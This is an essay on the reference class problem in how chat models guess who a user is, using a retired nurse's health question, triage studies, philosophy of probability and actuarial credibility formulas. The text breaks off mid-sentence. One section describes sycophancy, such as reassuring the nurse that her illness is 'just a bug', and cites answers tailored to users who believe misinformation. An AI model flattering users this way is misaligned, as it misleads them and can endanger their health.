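# How language models choose a reference class when modelling the user

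## The problem of deciding which group a user belongs to

The best answer to a question often depends on who is asking. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini rarely has this information, so its answer relies on a guess, usually unstated, about what kind of person sent the message. Every person belongs to many groups at once, and different groups can call for different answers. Probability theorists call this difficulty the reference class problem.

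A hypothetical user is a 74-year-old retired nurse who lives alone in a Yorkshire village. One evening she types, "Been right badly since Tuesday, no strength in me legs and off me food. I nursed thirty year so I'm not one to fuss. Does it want a doctor?"

An assistant that treats her as a nurse can answer as it would a working clinician. It can ask for her pulse, her blood pressure and any new medicines, use clinical terms and leave out the explanations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of test conversations that checks, among other things, whether a model fits its language and depth to a layperson or a professional.

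Treating her as an old person gives more reason for alarm. *GIST of the stomach masquerading as recurrent falls in an older adult*, a case report and review, reports that illness presents atypically in 34 to 53% of emergency patients aged 65 and over. Common atypical symptoms include fatigue, poor appetite and reduced mobility, which are close to what she describes. A heart attack in this age group may cause little or no chest pain.

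A user's dialect suggests where she is from, which is relevant because routes to medical care vary by place. In England, people usually try a family doctor or the 111 phone line before the emergency department. Her dialect might also suggest, on much weaker evidence, that she has little schooling and needs short words and firm instructions, but a reply written that way would be absurd if she were a nurse.

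She also belongs to the large group of people who ask a chatbot about their health. Dodds reports in *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds* that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) adds that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours. If she asks at nine in the evening, "see your doctor" is poor advice, because she needs to know whether the problem can wait until morning and whom to ring if it can't.

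All four descriptions are true of her. Choosing the wrong one could do harm by leading the assistant to underrate or overrate the urgency of her case, and assistants already make both errors on such questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home.

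### The statistical syllogism

The inference that each group invites has an old form, the statistical syllogism:

- A share *p* of group F are G.
- This person is an F.
- So the probability that this person is a G is *p*.

F is the reference class, the group whose known features are used to judge one of its members, and G is the attribute in question. This argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, unlike a deductive one, and its strength depends on *p*.

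*Emergency Presentations With Nonspecific Complaints* (Karakoumis, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) reports that between 51 and 59% of patients with vague complaints such as general weakness have an acute disorder. The nurse complains of weakness, so these figures would put her chance of having one at a little over half. But those patients had gone to hospital, and she is typing at home. Among people at home who feel weak, the share is presumably much lower. Narrowing the group to people over seventy may raise it again.

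Narrowing the group to people who say they don't fuss may raise the estimated risk further, since someone who plays down her symptoms is more ill than she sounds. *BayesBench* (2026) makes this point about medical questions in general. Anxious patients overstate their condition and dismissive ones understate it, so a model has to work out how a patient reports symptoms before it can judge the urgency. At least for medical questions, then, a model can't avoid the problem by refusing to guess about the person.

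Nothing in the syllogism itself picks F. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing it, and they disagree.

### Why predicting text rewards guessing who wrote it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and learns to predict what follows. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a User and an Assistant and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless.

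Nobody asks the model in pre-training to work out who wrote a document. Working it out helps all the same. The probability of the next words is an average over the kinds of author *a* who might have produced the text so far:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(next | *a*, text) × P(*a* | text)

The last factor gives the probability that the user belongs to each group. A network need not compute the sum in this form, but one that predicts well must produce a result close to it.

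*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, then recovered the author's type from the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the network. When it started from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

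Suppose that each token is one proposition and that the two sets of beliefs are equal in size and don't overlap. An O-type author will then open with five statements from a single set one time in sixteen, and even a perfect guesser would mistake that author for an A or a B. A perfect guesser would therefore be right 47 times in 48, or 98% of the time. On those assumptions, the network's 2% error rate was about as low as the evidence allowed, and the authors it misplaced were the ones whose first few statements looked like another group's.

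Real authors don't fall into three distinct types, and Andreas grants that real models infer less neatly. A chat model also writes the Assistant's lines, not the user's. But training pushes a model to infer who the reader is as well as who the writer is. A doctor on a web forum writes differently to a colleague than to a frightened parent, so a model that has inferred who is asking will predict the doctor's reply better.

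### From default user to answer

There are three steps between the nurse's message and the reply, and they are worth separating because a model can do one well and another badly.

When a conversation gives a model little evidence about the user, the model assumes a default kind of person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) measures this default by asking each model questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes, twenty times with no information about the user. It treats the most common answer to each question as the model's "default culture". *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that accept speech, found that most of them gave adult-style answers to text prompts with no cue to age. The adult default fits the nurse, though a more specific one, such as an adult of thirty-five, would not.

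A model infers which group a user belongs to from cues. A cue is anything in the input that suggests a group. "I nursed thirty year" is an explicit cue because it all but names the occupation, while the missing *s* on "year" is an implicit one. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answer because of something it inferred about the user that the user did not ask it to consider. A model asked "What color is a football?" may infer from the spelling that the user is American and answer "brown", whereas "colour" would have led it to answer "black and white", and a neutral answer would mention both balls.

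Jin and colleagues draw the process as a graph in which the message affects two hidden variables, its meaning and the user's background, and both can affect the answer. The model personalizes its answer if changing the background while holding the meaning fixed would change the distribution of answers. In 2024 they judged that nobody could find the background variable inside a large model and set it directly, so they rewrote each question in another group's style and compared the replies. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the rewriting changes who appears to have written the question and nothing else.

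Models don't always take the last step, which is to adapt the answer to the user's group. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, models that identified a speaker's gender with high accuracy did not reliably adapt their answers to it. For age, however, hearing a voice pushed the answers toward the version for a child, and no model adapted properly to both children and adults.

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient, aged 38 with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, thirty times each. Average severity scores varied little between languages, from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, but the model advised going to the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Wong argues that the model infers the patient's country from the language and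 then applies that country's habits of care. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by 47 to 77 percentage points in the other five languages but by only 10 in English, which suggests that the model already assumed English speakers were American. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 6.7%. The model's written reasoning never mentioned geography.

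The explanation is incomplete. When every patient was said to be in the United States, the model gave emergency advice for 97% of Chinese prompts and 40% of English ones, so language must have done more than signal the patient's country. The test was also small, covering one model and one set of symptoms.

### How the guess can go wrong

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or reassuring a user more than the facts support. The nurse who says she is not one to fuss almost invites it. Telling her "With your experience you'll know it's just a bug" would please her, but it might keep her at home with a failing heart. Jin and colleagues include a similar case, in which users believe misinformation and an answer tailored to them pleases them immediately but harms everyone else.

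Stereotyping means treating a user as having the traits of a group without adequate evidence about that user. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) traces it to a badly chosen reference class, using a familiar example from philosophy. A woman at a club took the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, for an attendant because the club's attendants were Black. She would have done better to consider whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner dress. Similarly, the nurse's thirty years of nursing are a better guide than her dialect to how much medicine she knows.

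A bad choice of class doesn't explain every error, though. Most people who write in Japanese are in Japan, so the inference in Wong's test is sound for most of them, but it is wrong for the Japanese speaker in California. For that case, Wong proposes that the system ask where the patient is.

A model can also give different answers to the same facts. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient worried about money and work, and that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models made 26% more errors on the patient versions than on the clinical ones. Agreement between a model's answers to the clinical and patient versions averaged 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one case, "no hallucinations"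 in the clinical version became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in a patient's version. Eight of eleven models answered the clinical version correctly, but eight answered the patient's version with a form of dementia partly defined by visual hallucinations.

These voices are registers rather than dialects, and their retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so Singh and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to manner of speaking. Missing facts can't explain all of it either, because in 84 retellings the original case happened to appear word for word after the patient's story, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than on the clinical version.

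### Grundy and its list of stereotypes

The computer scientist Elaine Rich worked on the same problem in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). The paper opens with two examples. In the first, a stranger asks a librarian for books on China. In the second, a caller asks a drug company about one of its products. The caller may be a doctor, a patient or a government regulator, and each needs a different answer.

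Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels. It used stereotypes that Rich wrote by hand. Each was a cluster of traits, with values on scales from −5 to 5 and a confidence rating for each from 0 to 1000. Every new user began as ANY-PERSON, a default user with middling values and very low ratings, so that anything more specific would override them. Events called triggers then activated other stereotypes. The name John activated MAN, which included a taste for fast plots and a distaste for romance. Where stereotypes disagreed on a scale, Grundy took an average weighted by their ratings. For a woman who called herself a feminist and an intellectual, three stereotypes contributed to her score for piety, which came out at −3 with a confidence of only 423.

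Grundy could also correct a mistake. One user, John Greene, described himself as Jewish, and the program inferred from this that he had liberal politics and an interest in religion. It offered him a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun. When Greene declined, Grundy asked about its reasons for the suggestion one at a time until he said that the relationship of man to God didn't interest him. It then revised its model of him.

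Rich tested Grundy on 23 people, and by the end the program had 90 stereotypes. People liked the sound of 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). The gap probably overstates how well Grundy chose books, because its descriptions may also have helped. It chose which features of its own picks to mention based on the user's supposed tastes, while the random books were described with random features.

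Grundy's stereotypes changed with use. The MAN stereotype at first predicted a strong liking for speed and suspense, but both values fell considerably. Rich had written it for all adult American men, while the men who used Grundy were "some adult male intellectuals". The stereotype kept its name but came to describe Grundy's own users, who are a different reference class.

Early user-modelling systems chose from an open list of stereotypes, so anyone could see which one they assigned to a user. In *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, Kass and Finin (1989) define a user model as a store of "explicit assumptions" about the user, and are particularly interested in systems that keep it in a separate module. They warn that using a set of stereotypes creates two new problems, selecting the right one and recovering from a bad choice. A language model faces both problems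 but has no separate module for its assumptions about the user. Its "user model" therefore has to mean whatever it has inferred about the person, stated or not, and it uses the groups that training happened to make useful.

Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, argued that a model inferred from behavior consists mostly of guesses, so a system must record how sure it is of each one and revise them as evidence comes in. For each trait, Grundy stored a confidence rating and the stereotypes that had led to the guess. Chat assistants do not show their users a comparable record. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models attribute demographic traits to whoever wrote a question, warns that once a model states such a guess, other software can log it and act on it, building a profile that the user cannot inspect or correct.

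## What philosophers say about judging one person by a group

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In much of the book, he reasons from a group to its members. For example, if eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, what can we infer about John Smith, who is fifty? In a passage reprinted in *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014), Venn starts instead with John Smith and asks which group to put him in.

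Venn's Smith is an Englishman with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. Like everyone else, he belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things", and his prospects look much better if he is judged as a man of fifty than as a consumptive. Venn also imagined conflicting statistics, in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten consumptives. Both figures can be true, but even together they don't settle whether Smith should move there. If consumptive English people make up less than a tenth of each group, the share of them whom Madeira harms could be anything from none to all.

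A single earlier case is no better as a guide. The economist William Stanley Jevons accepted a rule that someone who has seen one shark with a pilot fish should give odds of two to one that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked which features the next sighting had to share with the first, such as the ocean, the season or the species of shark. Until someone answers, no one can apply the rule, because it is unclear which sightings to count.

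### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the reference class problem, thought the solution was obvious. In *Probability and Induction* (1938), he considers how likely a man of forty with tuberculosis is to die. A doctor could use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach's rule is to use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", which here means men of forty with tuberculosis. A cautious doctor will order an X-ray to narrow the class further.

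The argument for the rule is that following it wins more bets. Suppose an event B happens to half the members of a class. Someone who always bets on B wins 50% of the time. If the class is divided into two equal parts, so that B happens to a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second, someone who bets against B in the first part and on B in the second wins 75% of the time.

Narrowing the class never lowers this score, but it doesn't always raise it. If B happens to 60% of one half of the class and 80% of the other, the best bet is on B in both halves, and the gambler wins 70% of the time with or without knowing about the division. So for a yes-or-no decision, a narrower class helps only if it would change the decision.

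Reichenbach thought the resulting figure described the class, not the patient, and he called what the doctor says about this man a "posit", a kind of wager. A friend of the patient might object that other people's deaths are irrelevant, since this man may be one of the few who recover. The reply is that believing the most likely outcome, here and in similar cases, gives the most correct predictions in the long run. That justifies the policy to someone who makes many predictions, but only one of them is about the patient, and if he is an exception, correct predictions about other people don't help him.

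The rule also depends heavily on the word "reliable", because classes quickly become small as they narrow. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a million combinations, so the records of a million patients would average about one patient per combination. If three of five similar patients had an acute disorder, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. The narrowest class, people exactly like the retired nurse with no strength in her legs, contains only her, and her condition is the unknown. Reichenbach does not specify how many cases a class needs.

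A larger sample would ease that difficulty. It would help less when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, because then neither counts as the narrowest.

### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay on that evidence.

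Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* changes the case so that fewer people paid and more groups are involved. The defendant is now Alfred, a Canadian and former Boy Scout.

| Group at the rodeo | Members | Paid | Chance that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attendees | 1,000 | 10 | .99 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | .33 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | .1 |

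Reichenbach's rule rules out the .99 figure, since the Canadians and the Scouts are both narrower groups within the crowd. It doesn't settle which of the other two figures to use. Canadian former Scouts are a narrower class than either, but Alfred may be the only one, and the court is still trying to find out whether he paid.

We can learn more from the counts together than separately, though. Ten people paid and nine of them were Scouts, so only one non-Scout paid. If Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, the other two Canadians are non-Scouts, and at most one of them can have paid. Since two Canadians paid, Alfred must be one of them, and the chance that he sneaked in is zero. If all three Canadians were Scouts, the chance is one in three.

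So the answer depends on how far the two groups overlap, which neither percentage measures. The result is also fragile. If eleven people had paid instead of ten, both of the other Canadians could have been payers, and the counts alone would no longer clear him.

### Homogeneous classes and competing ones

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous. A class F is homogeneous for an attribute G if no further feature C divides it into parts where G is more or less common:

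P(G | F and C) = P(G | F), for every C

Salmon had to exclude features that mention the outcome, because "will die this year" would perfectly separate the patients who die from those who survive in any class. Taking the broadest homogeneous class keeps irrelevant features out. For example, dividing forty-year-old men with tuberculosis by the first letter of their surnames would not change the death rate, but it would leave the doctor with fewer records from which to estimate it.

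Homogeneous classes can't conflict as Alfred's do. If the Canadians at the rodeo were homogeneous, the Scouts among them would have paid at the Canadian rate. If the Scouts were homogeneous, those same people would have paid at the Scout rate. The rates differ, so at least one of the groups must contain subgroups that paid at different rates.

It is much harder to show that a class contains no relevant subgroups, because Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that no finite amount of data can verify this. Checking one feature at a time isn't enough. Suppose a treatment helps 80% of young men and old women but only 20% of old men and young women, and the four groups are equal in size. Then neither age nor sex makes any difference on its own, but together they make a large one. In a fully deterministic world,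 the search would end only at classes where everyone has G or no one does, and the doctor couldn't say which of those the patient was in.

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg defined probabilities as intervals, which need not narrow to a single number. His rules determine which known frequencies count towards each interval. Suppose an object belongs to two classes, and 90% of the things in one class have some property, while 40% of those in the other do. If the 90% class lies wholly inside the other, it takes precedence, and the probability that the object has the property is 90%. If neither class contains the other, the two frequencies conflict, and the probability may be the whole interval from 40% to 90%, or in some cases from 0 to 100%.

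Kyburg also had a rule for classes with little data. If five cases give a range of 15 to 95% and a large survey of a broader class gives 58 to 62%, the two ranges don't contradict each other, so we use the survey's range. This fixes part of Reichenbach's rule, because we no longer choose a tiny class merely for being narrow.

On this approach, someone who knew only the two percentages for Alfred's narrower groups might put the chance that he didn't pay between .1 and .33. The whole range is well below a half, so the organisers should drop the case. If the range extended from below a half to above it, they couldn't use it to decide. The true frequency may also lie outside the range. People who belong to two unusually honest groups may be more honest than either group as a whole, and on Bolinger's counts, a lone Canadian Scout certainly paid.

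### Why Bayesians have the problem too

Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism, which defines probability as the frequency of an attribute in a class and so requires a class to be specified first. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that versions of every other main interpretation of probability also face the problem.

The classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The result depends on what someone counts as a case. A ball of unknown colour has one chance in two of being red if the cases are red and not red, and one in three if they are red, white and blue. Logical probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence. Propensity theorists treat probability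 as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result. That tendency depends on whether they describe the set-up as this patient, this patient in this hospital, or this patient in this hospital with a tired surgeon.

Subjectivists, who include many Bayesians, take a probability to be a person's degree of confidence. Some require only that these degrees obey the rules of probability. On this view, a person needs no reference class, but may be 99% or 1% sure that Alfred sneaked in, depending on their initial opinions. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should use these probabilities as a guide. A subjectivist who adds that confidence should match known frequencies has to say which frequencies, and so must still choose a reference class.

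Hájek proposes treating all probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of surviving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and no fact determines which is his real chance. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which chance to act on.

A Bayesian would answer that you should act on the probability given everything you know. This at least rules out choosing a convenient group and ignoring the rest of what you know.

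A Bayesian who uses everything known about a person needs the probability of G given that the person is F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on. When the list is long, no records give that probability. The rates of G among English people and among consumptives, for example, don't determine the rate among people who are both. Bayesians have to fill the gap with prior assumptions about which people resemble one another, and choosing those assumptions is much the same problem as choosing a reference class. People who start from different assumptions often come to agree as data accumulate, but here they may not, because nobody else fits the full description.

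*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that interpreting probabilities as degrees of confidence doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain them. The problem may shrink when one system makes predictions about many people, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues, but it remains for each individual.

A language model is roughly in the Bayesian's position. It can use the whole message, so it does not have to pick one group and discard the others, and its assumptions about who resembles whom come from training. Two models with different training could therefore infer different things about the nurse even if both used everything she wrote.

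### The Cosmos Club

The historian John Hope Franklin, the first Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, was giving a dinner there the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman took him for an attendant because he was Black. She called him over, held out her coat ticket and ordered him to bring her coat. He replied that all the attendants were in uniform and that one of them might help her.

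On one view, the woman reasoned badly, because Franklin's clothes put him in a better reference class than his race did. Bolinger discusses a more charitable reading by Tamar Gendler. On this reading, nearly all the Black men in the club were staff, so her guess that Franklin worked there took proper account of the statistics and may have been rational even though he wore a suit.

Which reading is right depends on how often the attendants went without uniform. Suppose there were thirty Black attendants and one Black member in a suit. If one attendant in ten was out of uniform at any time, three attendants and one member would fit what she saw, and the chance that she was looking at an attendant would be 75%. If only one in a hundred was, the chance would be 23%. If Franklin was right that they all wore uniform, the chance was zero and she did reason badly.

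This explanation works only because the attendants had a uniform. If the staff wore their own suits and almost every Black man at the club worked there, she would have no obvious better reference class. With enough Black staff, her guess could be as reliable as anyone wanted, yet many people would still think she treated Franklin badly.

### When the statistics are sound

Bolinger places the fault in the step from thinking a claim likely to accepting it. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means no longer looking for evidence and ignoring the chance of error when making decisions. A high probability doesn't always justify that step. Kyburg showed why in 1961 with a lottery puzzle. If a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but anyone who accepts that each ticket will lose must conclude that no ticket will win. Anyone who reasoned this way about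 Alfred's rodeo would convict all 1,000 people, including the ten who paid.

The test that Bolinger proposes compares two rankings of the available actions, one using the actual probability and one treating the claim as certain. If the best action is the same in both, it does no harm to accept the claim. The woman could hand Franklin her ticket or wait for someone in uniform. Let *p* be the chance that he is staff, *g* what she gains by getting her coat sooner if he is, and *c* the cost of the mistake if he isn't. Handing him the ticket is better only if

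*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *p* at .95, waiting is better if the harm from a mistake is more than nineteen times her gain from being right, which is a minute or two. If she had been certain, she would have handed over the ticket, so she fails the test and should not have taken for granted that Franklin was staff.

Reichenbach had made a similar point about stakes without drawing the moral conclusion. It is worth going to the station to meet a friend if there is one chance in three that he will arrive by train, but not if there is one chance in a hundred.

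Bolinger grants that a single affront like the one to Franklin may be slight, but argues that such affronts add up. Many other people will make the same guess about him for the same reason, and together they make it hard for Black people to show that they hold senior positions. Bolinger compares this to Derek Parfit's story of a thousand torturers, who each press a button that raises every victim's pain by too little to notice, but together leave the victims in agony.

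Judging by group can also make every error affect the same party. Bolinger describes a case, taken from a 1945 lawsuit, in which a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. If a court relied on that figure whenever it had no other evidence, it would hold the large company liable for every such accident, including those caused by the small company's buses. Similarly, a language model that always assumes the user belongs to the majority group will make all its errors about the minority. If it assumes that everyone who writes in Japanese is in Japan, it will be wrong only about those who are elsewhere.

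Because one model talks to many people, it can also produce Bolinger's pattern by itself. The guess made by the woman at the club would not have added up to much unless thousands of others had made it too.

Bolinger accepts that figures about a demographic group can sometimes justify a high degree of confidence about one of its members, and objects only to taking the conclusion for granted. Sarah Moss and Rima Basu doubt that the figures can justify even that confidence. Moss argues that a person can decide to act differently from the rest of the group, and that anyone predicting the person's conduct has to keep this possibility open. By contrast, to judge whether a tumour is cancerous, it is enough to know that its size and shape track the causes of cancer.

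This suggests that an assistant has better grounds for some guesses about the nurse than for others. Her age affects how a heart attack would feel, and she has no say in that, so guessing her symptoms from her age resembles the inference about the tumour. Whether she exaggerates, understands a drug leaflet or will follow advice depends partly on what she has chosen to do and learn, so figures for women of her age or dialect are weaker grounds for those guesses.

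Basu holds that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if nobody acts on it. If a waiter expects a Black diner to tip badly because of averages he has read, he may owe the diner an apology even if he serves him as well as anyone else. One objection is that people can't be at fault for believing what their evidence supports. Defenders of Basu's position answer that a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence to be justified, so the waiter should suspend judgment until he has it. They add that this doesn't require anyone to believe a falsehood.

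### Can anyone be judged without a group?

A more general reply to all three is that all evidence about a person relies on groups. Most people think it fairer to find a defendant liable on the word of a witness than on a statistic. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger gives the example of Alex. We may accept that Alex is guilty on the word of a witness who is 80% likely to be accurate, but not because 80% of some group he belongs to are guilty. Yet the witness's 80% is also a frequency. Reichenbach made the same point about history when he said that we believe Napoleon was ill at the battle of Leipzig because chronicles of that type have usually proved right when checked.

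Still, if Alex had been innocent, the witness would probably have said something else, while the figure for his group would have been almost the same. We can sensibly read "treat people as individuals" as a demand for evidence that would have changed with the facts about the person. By that standard, the nurse's report that she has been off her food since Tuesday is better evidence than anything about her village.

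Ignoring the group is not always kinder. If the assistant ignores the nurse's age, it will in effect treat her as an average adult and may miss an illness that looks different in old people. On Bolinger's view, accepting a claim about someone can be justified when failing to accept it would risk something equally serious. Franklin bore almost all the risk at the Cosmos Club, but in a medical conversation the user can be harmed whether the assistant wrongly relies on the group or wrongly ignores it.

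It also matters whether the person chose to give the cue. Bolinger imagines a Halloween party at another club, where all the staff are white and Franklin comes dressed in a staff uniform. A guest who hands him her coat ticket is just as mistaken as the woman in the real case, but he has little reason to complain, because a uniform is a public signal and he chose to wear it. The nurse also chooses to send a signal when she mentions her thirty years of nursing. She doesn't choose to signal with her dialect, or not in the same way, because she would have to change how she writes to avoid it.

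In another variation, a guest thinks he sees an attendant across the room and walks over to order a drink. He knows that all the staff wear nameplates and that he will be close enough to look for one before he speaks. Bolinger thinks the guest may take his guess for granted, because if it is wrong he will find out before he insults anyone. An assistant that asks the nurse whether she still keeps up with medicine has the same chance to catch a wrong guess.

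## How insurers and forecasters sort people into groups

An insurer has to quote a price to every applicant, so it has to put each one in a group even though philosophers disagree about how to choose the group. Actuaries, who calculate those prices, also have no rule for finding the one right group, but they have worked out how much a poor choice costs and how quickly a person's own record can make up for it.

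### Groups that are alike and groups that are large enough

Actuaries want the members of a group to face similar risks, which they call homogeneity. They also want the group to be big enough for its past claims to be a good guide to its future ones, which they call credibility. These aims conflict, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011) illustrates this with nurses. An insurer could split the class "nurse" into specialties. Nurses in the same specialty face more similar risks than nurses in general, but each specialty has fewer claims to learn from.

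Suppose an insurer expects 500 claims a year from the nurses it covers. According to figures in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter by Mahler and Dean (2001), the actual number will be within 10% of 500 in about 97% of years. If the insurer divides the nurses into ten specialties with 50 expected claims each, the number for any one specialty will be within 10% of 50 in only a little over half of years.

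Many actuaries treat a class's claim rate as fully reliable once it is based on 1,082 claims, which gives it a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true rate. This gives a numerical threshold for Reichenbach's "reliable statistics", but the 90% and the 5% are chosen by judgment. A 99% chance of being within 1% would require 66,349 claims.

Classes can also be too broad. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft standard for US actuaries approved for comment in 2023, describes "assessment societies" that sold life insurance at rates that ignored age, and failed. A price based on the average member overcharges the young and undercharges the old. If the young leave, the average cost of the remaining members rises and the society has to raise its price, which drives out more of the young. Actuaries call this adverse selection.

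Choosing a better feature can ease the conflict. Houses at the same distance from a river may flood at very different rates if some stand on a ridge. A few classes based on height above the water will separate them, but finer divisions of distance won't. Even so, the American Academy of Actuaries holds that there is "no one statistically correct risk classification system", because the right balance depends on what the system is for. Similarly, the retired nurse's age matters more for judging urgency, while occupation matters more for choosing words.

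### Weighing a person's record against the group

Mahler and Dean describe a population of drivers who average one accident every five years, or .20 a year. One driver has had three accidents in the last five years, or .60 a year. Careful drivers sometimes have bad luck, so .60 is probably too high a forecast for this one, but .20 ignores the record entirely. The best forecast probably lies in between:

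estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. We can find the best Z by considering how each half of the formula can go wrong.

- A person's record is noisy. If single observations vary around that person's true average with variance *s*², the average of *n* observations varies around it with variance *s*²/*n*.
- The group average is wrong for anyone who differs from the group. If the true averages of its members have variance *t*², that is the expected squared error from using the group average alone.

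The expected squared error of the mixture is then

Z² × *s*²/*n* + (1 − Z)² × *t*²

This is smallest when Z × *s*²/*n* equals (1 − Z) × *t*², which gives

Z = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = *s*²/*t*²

*k* measures how noisy one observation is compared with how much the members of the group really differ. It is also the number of observations at which the record and the group get equal weight. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter, presents this as the Bühlmann model, named after the actuary who published it in 1967.

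Suppose taxi firms cost an insurer an average of £100 per car per year, and one firm has cost £300. Suppose also that *k* is 20 and that each car insured for one year counts as one observation.

| Observations | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .10 |
| 5 | 5/25 = .2 | .2 × .30 + .8 × .10 = .14 |
| 20 | 20/40 = .5 | .5 × .30 + .5 × .10 = .20 |
| 80 | 80/100 = .8 | .8 × .30 + .2 × .10 = .26 |

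For yes-or-no outcomes, a group average of 10% with *k* = 20 counts for as much as twenty earlier observations of the person, two of them a yes. A Bayesian would calculate the same estimate if people's true chances followed a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were twice that, *k* would be only about 4, and five observations of the person would slightly outweigh the group average.

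Narrowing the class therefore usually brings the group average closer to the person. It also makes the members more alike, which raises *k* and gives the person's own record less weight.

The insurer still has to choose the class, but the formula makes a bad choice matter less as the record grows. Suppose the insurer could also have put the taxi firm in a class that averages .20, again with *k* = 20. With no record, the two classes give estimates .10 apart. After five observations the estimates are .14 and .22, so most of the gap remains. After eighty they are .26 and .28.

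Actuaries use the same formula to set a rate for a nursing specialty, with the specialty's claims as the "own record" and all nurses as the group. An insurer can then start with the broad class and give the narrow one more weight as claims accumulate, rather than choosing between them as Reichenbach's rule requires. This works when one class lies inside the other. When two classes only overlap, as the Scouts and the Canadians did at Alfred's rodeo, the formula can use only one group average.

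An assistant starts each new conversation with *n* at or near zero, so it has only some group average to use. Under the formula, its estimates would move away from that average as the nurse writes more, and would move faster for traits on which people like her differ widely. Experiments are needed to show whether language models do this.

### Why deleting a trait doesn't remove its influence

Laws in many places forbid insurers to use certain traits, such as ethnicity or sex. The obvious way to comply is to delete the trait from the data, but other features can act as proxies that carry information about it.

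*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of two kinds of information linked to race or ethnicity. In some countries, native language is closely linked to race but has little effect of its own on claims, so an insurer that uses it is mostly using race. Diabetes is harder to deal with because it raises medical costs directly and is also more common in some ethnic groups.

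One worked example uses an invented health insurance portfolio of 589 people. Women in it claim more often than men, and most of the smokers are women. The table shows claims per person.

| | Women | Men | Both, ignoring sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | .241 | .167 | .229 |
| Non-smokers | .214 | .159 | .176 |

Smoking adds .027 to the claim rate among women and .007 among men. An insurer that has never recorded anyone's sex would see only the last column and conclude that smoking adds .053. This figure is higher because women have higher claim rates and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. When the insurer charges smokers more, it is therefore charging them partly for probably being women, even if they are men.

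In symbols, let *x* stand for the features the insurer may use, *d* for the protected trait, and μ(*x*, *d*) for the expected cost of someone with both. The price that ignores the trait is

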